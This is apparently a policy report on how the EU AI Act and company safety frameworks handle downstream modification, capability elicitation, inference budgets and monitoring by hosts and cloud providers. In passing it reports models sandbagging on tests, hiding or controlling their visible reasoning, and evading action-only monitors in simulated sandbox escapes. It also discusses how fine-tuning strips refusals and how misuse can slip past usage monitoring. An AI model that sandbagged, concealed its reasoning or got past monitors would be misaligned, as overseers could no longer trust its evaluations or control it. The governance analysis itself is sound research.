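The Commission chose a ratio because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute. Its draft had used a fixed figure, about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP according to *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

The model with 70 billion weights was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so one third of its training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier who changed all the weights would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed that. Training an adapter on 100 million tokens takes at most 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so it would take about 50,000 such adapters to reach one third, whereas about 70 would have reached the draft's figure. Loading an adapter that someone else has trained, connecting a document store or adding tools takes no training compute.

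Much larger changes also fall below the threshold. Another company could turn this base model into a reasoning model using about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though few changes after pre-training improve a model's abilities more.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes one third of the relevant legal threshold. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. For the 70-billion-weight model, the substitute is one 63rd of the normal figure, and about 800 adapters would reach it. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore lower the amount of compute at which its customers become providers.

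The ratio also leaves a gap when two companies share the work. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another modifies it with 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total exceeds 10²⁵, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk. A single company that did both would have to notify the Commission. But because the original provider stayed below 10²⁵ and the modifier used only 31% of the original compute, neither has the stricter duties based on the compute thresholds alone.

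It is also unclear whether one company's successive modifications are counted together. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, finds no answer in the guidelines and advises companies to keep a running total.

### What the case-by-case wording could reach

The one-third figure is only indicative, but the European Commission has stated it more firmly in some places than in others. In a general FAQ, it wrote that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third. In its AI Act Service Desk answers, online in April 2026, it again called the figure indicative and said the test is whether the modification changes the model significantly. It also expects more modifiers to qualify as providers as people use more compute for modifications.

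The Commission could therefore argue that a modification is significant even if it uses little compute. The best example is fine-tuning that removes a leading model's refusals, which can make the model much more dangerous with very little compute. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), an article by compliance practitioners, reports that the problem of risky changes that need little compute was raised in the public consultation on the guidelines. It cites an academic classification that treats fine-tuning, distillation and jailbreaking by altering a model's parameters as substantial changes. Changes that don't affect the model's risks, architecture or generality would usually not count.

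Loading an existing adapter falls between these cases because it requires no training but changes the weights in use. If a company sold the combined model under its own name, the Commission could reasonably consider what the adapter does instead of how much compute it took to train.

The guidelines concern changes to the model, so they are harder to apply to retrieval and tools. Endal and colleagues describe two companies that concluded they were not providers of the underlying model. One sells chatbots built on GPT-4 with custom prompts and retrieval. The other, the Swiss company Unique AI, builds agents for banks and insurers from existing models, using retrieval, chains of prompts and database queries. These are the companies' own assessments, made with professional advice, and a regulator or court could disagree.

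Treating a modifier as a provider might also achieve little. If the original model has no systemic risk, the modifier has to document the change, adopt a copyright policy for the added data and publish a summary of that data, but doesn't have to test whether the model has become dangerous. But someone who significantly modifies a model with systemic risk has stricter duties, including testing, because the Commission presumes that the new model is also among the most capable.

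In either case, the duties apply only to someone who places the model on the EU market. A company's internal use can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A person who fine-tunes a model at home for a private attack is not a provider, however much they change the model.

### Judging a modification by changed behaviour

A test based on behaviour would measure how much a modification changes what a model does, instead of how much compute the modification used. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

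Their preferred method gives each model a score for four broad cognitive abilities and adds up the differences:

d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|,

where o stands for the original model's scores and a for the altered model's. In an invented example, a model that goes from 3.0, 2.5, 4.0 and 3.5 to 3.2, 2.5, 4.6 and 3.5 has moved by 0.8. If several modifications push each score in a consistent direction, their distances add up exactly. A company could not avoid the test by dividing one large change into many small ones, provided that the regulator always compared the result with the original.

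The other method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A κ of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as two independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose both models get 80% of four-option questions right and choose the same option 90% of the time. Two independent models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 65%, of the questions. Then κ is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71.

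Either method could detect a change that the compute test misses because it took little compute, but each makes errors. The ability scores are deliberately broad, and Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are unsuitable for detecting a model that has improved only at a few specific tasks. Many dangerous modifications would be like that. Comparing answers can reveal a narrow change if the regulator picks questions from the right field. But κ also falls when a model gets worse or makes different mistakes, so a harmless change may look important. Removing knowledge from a model is much easier than adding it, so a behavioural test that didn't distinguish improvement from decline would flag many models that had become weaker.

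Both methods exclude additions around the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard better prompts, scaffolds, tools and repeated sampling as changes to the system, even when these improve results. They treat steering vectors the same way but count learned prefixes as fine-tuning, although neither changes the original weights.

| What another company does to the 70-billion-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above one third? | Would the behavioural study treat it as a change to the model? |
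|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on 6 trillion more tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| Adds reasoning training | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| Trains an adapter on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | No | Yes |
| Loads an existing adapter | None | No | Probably, since the weights in use change |
| Adds retrieval, tools or a scaffold | None | No | No |

The compute test takes almost no effort, since a modifier only has to multiply a few numbers. A behavioural test requires running both models on a large set of questions, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call moderately burdensome. The version based on κ works best with the probabilities that each model assigns to every option, which may be unavailable. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide how much change is too much.

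Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest experiments that could combine the two approaches. Researchers would apply a common method, such as LoRA fine-tuning, in varying amounts to several models and measure how much the ability scores changed. If compute or the amount of data predicted the change well, a regulator could use that quantity as an easier substitute for testing. The Commission's one-third rule is already based on an assumed link between compute and changed behaviour, but the study found that establishing such links requires experiments and that they will differ between methods. For dangerous modifications, a before-and-after test in the field of concern would probably be more useful than a compute ratio or a general measure of change.

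### Duties on the builder of a system

Someone who adds tools or retrieval to a model may still be the provider of an AI system, with duties that depend on how the system is used. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses in eight areas, among them employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and robust. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements.

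Article 25 transfers these duties to another company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that connects to a general chat system, writes a prompt template and has the system rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without training anything. Under the model rules, by contrast, a company could use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to change the 70-billion-weight model and probably acquire no duties.

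Adding tools or scaffolds to a high-risk system can also count as modifying it. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. CERRE lists new tools, data sources, scaffolds and system prompts among the changes that could affect compliance. A provider therefore has a reason to describe its system broadly at the start, so that later changes fall within the original assessment.

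This approach works less well when several systems affect one another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' surgical risk and feeds the ratings to systems that advise on anaesthesia and monitor for complications. An improvement to the first system changes what its ratings mean, so the others may perform worse without being changed themselves. The combination may have become more dangerous even though no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

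The EU also postponed the high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments agreed in 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Enforcement will depend heavily on national authorities, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their contact point.

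The Omnibus also added a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. The ban is relevant to image models with deepfake adapters because it concerns what a system produces, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

### A general agent that is not high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In its Service Desk answers, the European Commission explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both can apply. But the Act imposes no obligations for systems outside the high-risk, transparency and prohibited categories. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall outside them.

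Suppose a company connects the 70-billion-weight model to a command line, a library of hacking skills and a scaffold that makes repeated attempts, then sells the result as a tool for testing clients' networks. The model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so its provider has only the basic duties. The company that built the agent used no training compute, so it is unlikely to count as the provider of a modified model. Network testing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The company must still obey the Act's prohibitions and, where the transparency rules apply, tell people that they are dealing with AI or mark generated content. The Act does not require anyone to measure how well the agent can break into a network.

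The situation is better when an agent uses a model with systemic risk, because the model's provider must then consider autonomous behaviour and use in agents when it assesses risks. However, the provider may know little about a particular customer's tools.

Intended purpose is a poor test for general agents. CERRE describes an office assistant that gains planning and tool use and, when connected to a company's systems, begins to contribute to a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. The test in Article 25 is whether a person changed the system's purpose, but here the agent's own actions determined its effective purpose. It is also unclear whether an employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system when its personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs. Counting all such uses would turn a great many ordinary employers into providers.

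### Regulating downstream developers

Lawmakers could instead impose duties directly on people who modify models. Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung examined this option in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). They point out that downstream developers can make a model more dangerous by improving its capabilities or removing its safeguards, which can make rules on the original developer ineffective. The original developer can't foresee every modification, but whoever makes one knows what data and methods they used.

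The main difficulty is that downstream developers are numerous and varied, and new ones appear constantly. A regulator could not review a safety report for every celebrity adapter on Civitai, for example, and most small developers could not afford to write a good one. A broad duty would therefore burden many harmless projects, and people planning an attack would ignore it.

Williams and colleagues don't recommend such a broad duty. They expect governments will need to make original developers reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by restricting which changes customers can make. They also consider voluntary guidance and clearer rules on when a downstream developer is liable for harm. They think direct regulation may be justified where downstream developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

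That condition would narrow the group considerably. A law could apply to companies that sell systems designed for hacking, or that publish models with their safeguards removed, but not to a firm that fine-tunes a chatbot to answer questions about insurance. But the definition would have to cover tools and scaffolds as well as changes to weights, or the company with the network-testing agent would again have no duties. The law would also need a way to identify dangerous systems before harm occurs, since a builder's description of its product may be incomplete or false.

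### Regulating whole companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies instead of to each model above a compute threshold. The rules would cover a company based on a feature such as its annual spending on AI research and development. The company's duties could then cover its research, security and internal use of AI as well as the models it releases.

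This would remove several problems with counting training compute. A large developer could not escape its duties by training a smaller model and improving it with heavy inference or a better scaffold, because its status would not depend on the model. It also fits how these companies spend, since most research compute goes to work other than final training runs. A regulator could examine that work too, including experiments and systems that the company never sells.

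California and New York already base their stricter duties on a company's revenue as well as on training compute. A purely company-based rule would drop the compute condition. It might also use spending instead of revenue, since a new laboratory can spend billions before it sells much.

But company-based rules miss small developers who assemble systems from existing models. Provos and clearbluejar each searched for software flaws cheaply with open-weight models, and a five-person company could build and sell a similar system while staying far below a threshold meant for the largest AI developers. Lowering the threshold enough to include that company would also cover most of the software industry.

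How serious this is depends on how long large companies are the only ones with the most dangerous abilities. Rules on a few large companies would have covered Anthropic when Mythos took the lead in writing exploits, but such leads may last only months. Company-based rules are therefore a good way to give governments early notice of new capabilities, but they control those capabilities poorly once small groups can assemble them from published parts. To also cover those groups, lawmakers would have to base duties on what a finished system can do, which often only its builder can test.

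## Testing for what others could build

A developer that tests a model before release has to choose a scaffold, a token budget and a set of tools, and other people can choose better ones after release. If the model completes a dangerous task in the test, the developer knows it can, but a failure shows only that the model failed under those conditions. Testers therefore try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation, so that a failure is better evidence that the model can't do the task.

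### Why a test gives a lower bound

A tester can try only some of the possible combinations of scaffold, budget and tools, so

best result among the combinations tried ≤ best result among all combinations.

A model's test score can depend heavily on how much effort goes into elicitation. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a software repair test with little elicitation and 62% with a lot. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds. For one set of measurements, it spent two to three weeks of engineers' time on scaffolds for two models and less on the others.

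The missing technique may not exist when the developer runs its tests, or the developer may not think of it. Goemans and colleagues describe recursive self-aggregation, a new way of using extra inference compute, which made a Qwen model with 4 billion weights perform about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. Testers also leave out familiar techniques. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its safety tests had lacked chain-of-thought prompts or repeated attempts, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating capabilities was low.

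A low score can have other causes too. The model may refuse a dangerous request that it could carry out, or it may detect a test and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A score can also be too high, for instance if the answers were in the model's training data. So a benchmark percentage isn't strictly a lower bound on performance in real attacks, although a genuine success proves that the model can do that task.

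### What the Code of Practice requires

The EU's most detailed testing rules are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Its chairs assumed when drafting it that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

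Providers that sign the code must use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art. The code's examples are fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting inference compute, rate limits, scaffolds and tools. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. Their tests must also match how the provider expects people to use the model, including known uses of similar models. If a provider knows that customers run a rival's model in a hacking scaffold, it should test its own model in an equivalent one unless it can rule out similar use.

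Under the code, testers also need enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering time to find software faults and refusals that lower the score. Where appropriate, they should have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The provider must then explain to the AI Office how it elicited the model's abilities and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

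Some published tests already include parts of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' reports with the code, records hacking tests with flexible token limits and weapons-related tests that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

Several provisions deal with improvements after the test. When a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for later capability gains and for weak elicitation. It must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. It must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life at trigger points, which it can define by factors such as time, inference compute, user access or new tools.

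A provider must update its report to the AI Office when it has reason to think its case for release has been seriously weakened. The code's examples of what could weaken it include new tools, more inference compute, changes in how people build the model into systems, and better testing methods. If the provider itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months.

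The six-month rule exempts models whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. A provider might claim this exemption because the weights are the same, even though outsiders have published a much better scaffold. That would be a poor reading of the code, since the separate duty to update covers new uses and new testing methods, but a provider can only meet that duty if it knows about the scaffold.

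The larger weakness is that the code gives no figure for the token budget or the safety margin. This keeps the rules from becoming outdated, but the European Commission will have to judge each provider's choices. The code also covers a model only after it qualifies as having systemic risk. The 70-billion-weight model falls below the threshold, so these testing duties would apply only if the Commission designated it.

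### How company frameworks treat later gains

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how the company moved away from fixed numbers. The policy's early triggers used "effective compute", which combines growth in training compute with improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

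| Version | Regular interval | Other trigger | Allowance for later gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Test every 3 months | 4 times more effective compute | A buffer of 6 times |
| October 2024 | Test after 6 months of improvements to the trained model | 4 times more effective compute | Informal estimates |
| July 2026 | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | A significantly more capable or risky model | No fixed figure |

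The buffer of six was a required distance between the current model and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic dropped it because its methods couldn't confidently predict the right distance. In one field, it hadn't designed its tests to measure the buffer. Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter one led to rushed elicitation.

The 2023 policy also mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation. If that means training compute, 1% for the 70-billion-weight model would be 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, enough to generate about 450 billion tokens, or 9,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each. The 2024 version replaced this figure with a requirement to match the effort that attackers would probably make. The new standard is closer to measuring what others could build, but outsiders can't check it as easily.

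Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, each regular risk report covers all of its publicly available models. Between reports, Anthropic will publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model. It will also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither requirement mentions a new scaffold that an outsider builds for an existing model. Anthropic could respond to such a scaffold immediately, but the policy might let it wait until the next regular report, up to six months later, to publish an analysis.

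Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI instead treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It combines cheap automated tests with less frequent, more thorough ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the automated tests suit models that OpenAI updates often, and that the company can revisit an assessment when new evidence appears. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company is still developing tests for sandbagging and other problems.

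Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, list DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 among the company frameworks that focus on assessing and reducing risks before release. They report that DeepMind and Anthropic are both investing in forecasting capabilities, but say that developers can't yet base important safety decisions on these forecasts.

GovAI thinks Anthropic's more flexible policy is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow, but that the result depends on how the company applies the policy. To cover later gains in capability, a useful policy would at least name the techniques that prompt a new test and set a deadline for running it. A developer could write such a policy without claiming to know the right safety margin.

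### What could a particular actor achieve?

Testers can't practically measure a model's absolute maximum capability, because they would have to try every scaffold and spend without limit. Goemans and colleagues propose asking instead what capabilities an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. Testers then have a definite budget to match, and other people can examine the result.

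The table gives four examples. The third uses the code's definition of the outside attackers that providers must protect unreleased weights from, though the code doesn't require testers to use it. The other three are invented. The estimates assume that an actor spends half the budget on inference and pays $10 for an attempt of up to 50 million tokens, about the average cost in AISI's hacking tests. They also count one euro as one dollar.

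| Actor | Time | Budget | Attempts | Tools and materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One amateur | 1 month | $1,000 | 50 | Published scaffolds and skills, web search |
| Five skilled programmers | 3 months | $100,000 | 5,000 | Custom scaffolds, automated scaffold search, adapters |
| Ten security professionals | Several months | €1 million | 50,000 | Custom tools and existing attack infrastructure |
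| A state programme | Years | Far beyond a tester's | No useful estimate | Classified documents, specialised hardware, expert staff |

To estimate what the five programmers could build, a developer could give its own engineers $50,000 of inference, the best published scaffolds and a version of the model with few safeguards. The engineers would improve the scaffolds, train adapters where useful and record their best result. The developer could then report what this team achieved instead of claiming to know what the model can do in general.

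Testers can match attackers' budgets more easily than their time. A tester with 20 business days can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but can't easily reproduce the months attackers spend learning from failures and redesigning their tools. Automated scaffold search may close part of the gap. The number of attempts a budget covers also depends heavily on the model. Mythos Preview cost $204 per attempt on exploit writing, and at that rate €500,000 would pay for only about 2,450 attempts.

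These budgets also go out of date. The price of a given benchmark score has recently fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, in under two years the amateur's inference budget would buy as much as the five programmers' budget buys now. The change would be slower for someone who kept using the same weights.

Choosing the actor is a judgement about risk, and a developer could make a model look safer by choosing a weak actor. In Anthropic's policy, the actors for known types of chemical and biological weapons are people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new types, the actor is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that even with a well-chosen actor, a developer won't anticipate everything others might build. A state programme with classified material is the clearest example,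 because the developer can test for what such a programme could build only with a government's help.

### Three proposals for inference and reasoning

At the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Caparelli Piochi proposed three additions to the EU's code. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses.

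The declaration would state the maximum amount of reasoning in each call to the model, and auditors would check it against signed technical specifications and usage logs. This would show whether a safety test used the same limit as the product. But a limit on each call doesn't limit the total for a task. An agent that makes 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each uses 50 million tokens, as many as AISI allowed for its longest attempts in the first hacking study. A useful declaration would also state the maximum number of tokens a task can use, or that there is no maximum.

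Caparelli Piochi warns that a single agent task can involve hundreds of calls, and that total inference can far exceed the compute used in training. The second claim can be true of all customers together, but hardly of one task, because the 70-billion-weight model would have to generate about 45 trillion tokens to match its training compute. The more practical concern is that testing single calls misses what the model can do when it combines reasoning, tools and retrieval over many steps.

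Testing at the maximum budget would correct a known error. Caparelli Piochi notes that smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times as large running at standard settings. Such tests need not be expensive. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks would cost $5,000. Testers should also run smaller budgets to see whether performance is still rising at the maximum. If it is, the product's limit, rather than the model's ability, may be keeping the score down.

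Auditors could see the reasoning logs on request. Caparelli Piochi recognises that visible reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced an answer, and that logs are valuable only to the extent that it does. Developers would therefore have to disclose two practices that can weaken the match. These are latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal numbers instead of in text, and training that rewards individual reasoning steps.

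Recent evidence makes this proposal less dependable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. An auditor could therefore have a complete log and still not know how the model reached its result. Disclosing special training methods wouldn't fix this if greater capability alone reduces how much models need to write.

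But AISI concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. When it told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. So logs are still worth keeping. A written plan to cause harm is a good reason to investigate, but a log without one is weak evidence of safety. Auditors would learn more if the logs also recorded tool calls and token counts, which remain informative even when the written reasoning isn't faithful.

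### Looking for new techniques after release

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards such as those for GAIA and SWE-Bench, as well as research papers, public source code and social media. The code also lists public leaderboards, software repositories, forums and known malware as possible sources. When a new technique appears, the developer can try it on models already in use.

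Public results are a good source of techniques to test because researchers have strong reasons to publish large improvements, and a published scaffold is easy to try. But a high score isn't always a real gain, since scaffolds can fit one benchmark too closely and other researchers sometimes can't reproduce a leading result. A developer should therefore try a promising technique on its own tests of dangerous abilities before it changes its assessment. It could start with a small automated set and run a full test only if the gain exceeds a margin chosen in advance.

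Public monitoring misses what people keep private. Goemans and colleagues cite a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in late 2025, which a benchmark leaderboard would not have revealed. They recommend that developers also exchange information about threats and work with outside organisations that study how people use models. Under the code, providers should give independent testers free access to their most capable model versions and to those with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. These testers can find techniques that the provider missed, and the provider generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

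Even so, monitoring always comes after the discovery, and attackers can read a published method the same day the developer does. Regulators also need people who follow the research. In their 2025 statement, the chairs of the code's safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for studying frontier developments and working out what they meant for the office's work, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

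### Forecasting later gains

Forecasts could give earlier warning. Goemans and colleagues think that they are most promising for inference, because performance often follows a regular curve. If each doubling of the token budget adds b percentage points, then

score at budget T = score at budget T₀ + b × log₂(T/T₀).

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, and gains 4 percentage points each time the budget doubles. A budget of 320 million tokens is five doublings larger, so the forecast is 60%. A tester can check the trend at 20 million and 40 million tokens before relying on the forecast for larger budgets. The forecast will be too high if performance levels off before 320 million tokens. A better scaffold could also raise performance at every budget.

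Gains from scaffolds and tools are harder to predict because they depend on somebody having a new idea. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga covering 33 scaffolds, more than 70 model configurations and eight benchmarks. Predictions of exact scores became less accurate when the scaffold changed, but the ranking of the models stayed stable. A developer might therefore be able to decide which of its models to retest first, even if it can't predict how much they will improve.

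For now, forecasts are more useful for deciding when to test again than for showing that a model will remain safe. Anthropic's experience with its buffer shows the risk of treating a rough prediction as a guarantee. Developers could improve the method by publishing dated forecasts and later comparing them with what people achieved.

### If the weights are already public

A new gain is hardest to deal with when the developer has already published the weights. The code tells providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks are no longer acceptable, but doesn't explain how to recall downloaded copies. The developer can remove its own download page and ask other sites to do the same. This may slow the model's spread to new users, but people who have the file can keep using it and ignore any later safeguards.

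The developer can still investigate the gain and, if the code applies to it, tell the AI Office. It can also warn the people best placed to prevent harm. For a better hacking scaffold, that could mean telling software maintainers about the flaws the scaffold finds before describing the method publicly. The code's examples of safeguards include tools that help others reduce a model's risks, so the developer could also release a scanner or a detection system. Secrecy achieves little once a technique is public, but if it is still private, a detailed public warning could help attackers, so the developer may do better to inform a security agency and other developers first.

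Most of the useful choices come before release. Because the developer can't reverse publication of the weights, it should test against actors with more time and money than it would assume for a hosted model, and leave a larger margin for later gains. The tests should also include fine-tuning, since anyone with the weights can train them further. The code suggests staged access as one safeguard, with the weights withheld at first. Meanwhile, the developer can offer the model through its own service, invite outsiders to build on it, and find some of the gains while it can still decide not to publish. Caparelli Piochi would have the developer of an open-weight model state the inference budget in the documentation published with it. Others could then see how far the developer's tests went, but this wouldn't limit how much compute anyone uses later.

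## Where control remains after release

A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, but the weights do no harm until somebody runs the model on chips, supplies the documents, tools and adapters, and uses the output, for example to break into a network or order a piece of DNA. Different organisations can intervene at each step, and each sees only part of what is happening.

### The company that hosts the model

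Most people reach the leading models through a host, a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so every request passes through its machines. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, studied the documentation of four large hosts: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. All four record how many tokens each request uses and count reasoning tokens separately. A host can therefore notice when a customer is giving a model far more computation than usual, which a training compute total doesn't show. Auditors could also use these records to check a declared inference budget.

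Hosts also know something about who their customers are, though they rarely check as thoroughly as a bank does. Anthropic asks for identity documents in some circumstances. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but approved customers can have the content of their requests left out of them. Google keeps prompts and responses for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos.

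Limits on tokens per minute would slow an amateur with a new account, but a group with $100,000 to spend would look like any other business customer and could qualify for much higher limits. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest published tier allows up to 10 million. Most of the tokens an agent uses are input. AISI's first hacking study allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. If all of them were input, an attempt would take about 28 hours at the lower limit and 5 minutes at the higher one. At OpenAI, a customer qualifies for the highest tier after paying $1,000. A cap on total spending is more useful against long runs, provided the host knows when several accounts belong to the same person.

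The four hosts look for harmful content in different ways. Amazon sells a filter that the customer configures. Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of harm but keeps some filters always on, such as the one for child sexual abuse material. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers. OpenAI does its own monitoring and also offers a free classifier, which runs only when the customer's software calls it. A law that required only "output filtering" would give different protection at each company. A malicious customer also has no reason to switch on an optional filter.

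Fine-tuning can remove a model's own refusals, but it doesn't affect a separate classifier, a rate limit or the host's power to close an account. Ansari considers these outside controls the host safeguards most likely to survive when a customer modifies a model. Some models also have two sets of checks. For example, Google runs its own classifier on images that customers send to Anthropic's models through its platform.

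Tools are harder to supervise. If a tool runs on the host's servers, as in the isolated environment that OpenAI provides for agents, the host can restrict what the tool does. But many tools run on the customer's computer, so the host sees only the model's request and whatever result the scaffold returns. A scaffold can also divide a harmful job into steps that each look ordinary. Goemans and colleagues suggest limiting what agents can access and giving them unique identifiers so that the services they use can identify each agent's operator, which would help when those operators cooperate.

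When a host finds misuse, it can slow, suspend or close the account. It can also restrict one ability instead of the whole model, as OpenAI did when it limited GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking abilities to approved users. But closing an account doesn't retrieve anything the customer has already saved, and the customer may switch to another host or an open-weight model.

### The cloud provider

Someone who wants to avoid a host's controls can rent chips and run an open-weight model on them. The cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but normally not what they are running. It can check customers' identities, watch for unusual patterns of computing, or, in narrow circumstances, inspect content.

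Identity checks are the simplest of these. Ansari calls them technically straightforward for a single provider in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a companion survey of hardware controls. The difficulty is coordination, because a customer refused by one provider can spread the work across several others or move it to another country. Ansari also describes Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's proposal that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a regulatory threshold. Providers could do this without looking at the customer's data or code.

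Since 19 November, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Providers therefore need to know where these customers and their parent companies are based. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions (BIS, 2026). Because the rule depends on who the customer is and not on what the customer runs, it could hinder a large Chinese developer but wouldn't affect a criminal group with a company registered somewhere else.

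### Whether misuse stands out

Goemans and colleagues think monitoring for unusual computing patterns could work for tasks that are prone to misuse and much improved by extra inference, such as finding flaws in code. They doubt that such use stands out enough for a cloud provider to notice, or that it will continue to stand out.

The model with 70 billion weights shows why. An attempt of 50 million tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly four hours on one H100 running at half its peak speed. The five skilled programmers in the earlier example could afford 5,000 such attempts, which would take

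5,000 × 3.9 hours ≈ 20,000 chip-hours,

or about 27 chips for a month. Training the model took 5,000 chips for about the same time. Inference often uses chips less efficiently than this, so the true figure could be several times higher, but many ordinary companies rent that much. A system of warnings designed to catch large training runs would miss it completely.

The signal also weakens over time. Ansari points out that as models and software become more efficient, the same capability needs less computation, so an alarm set to catch dangerous use today would miss equally dangerous use later. Monitoring power consumption has similar problems. Large training runs draw high, steady power, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms, even for training.

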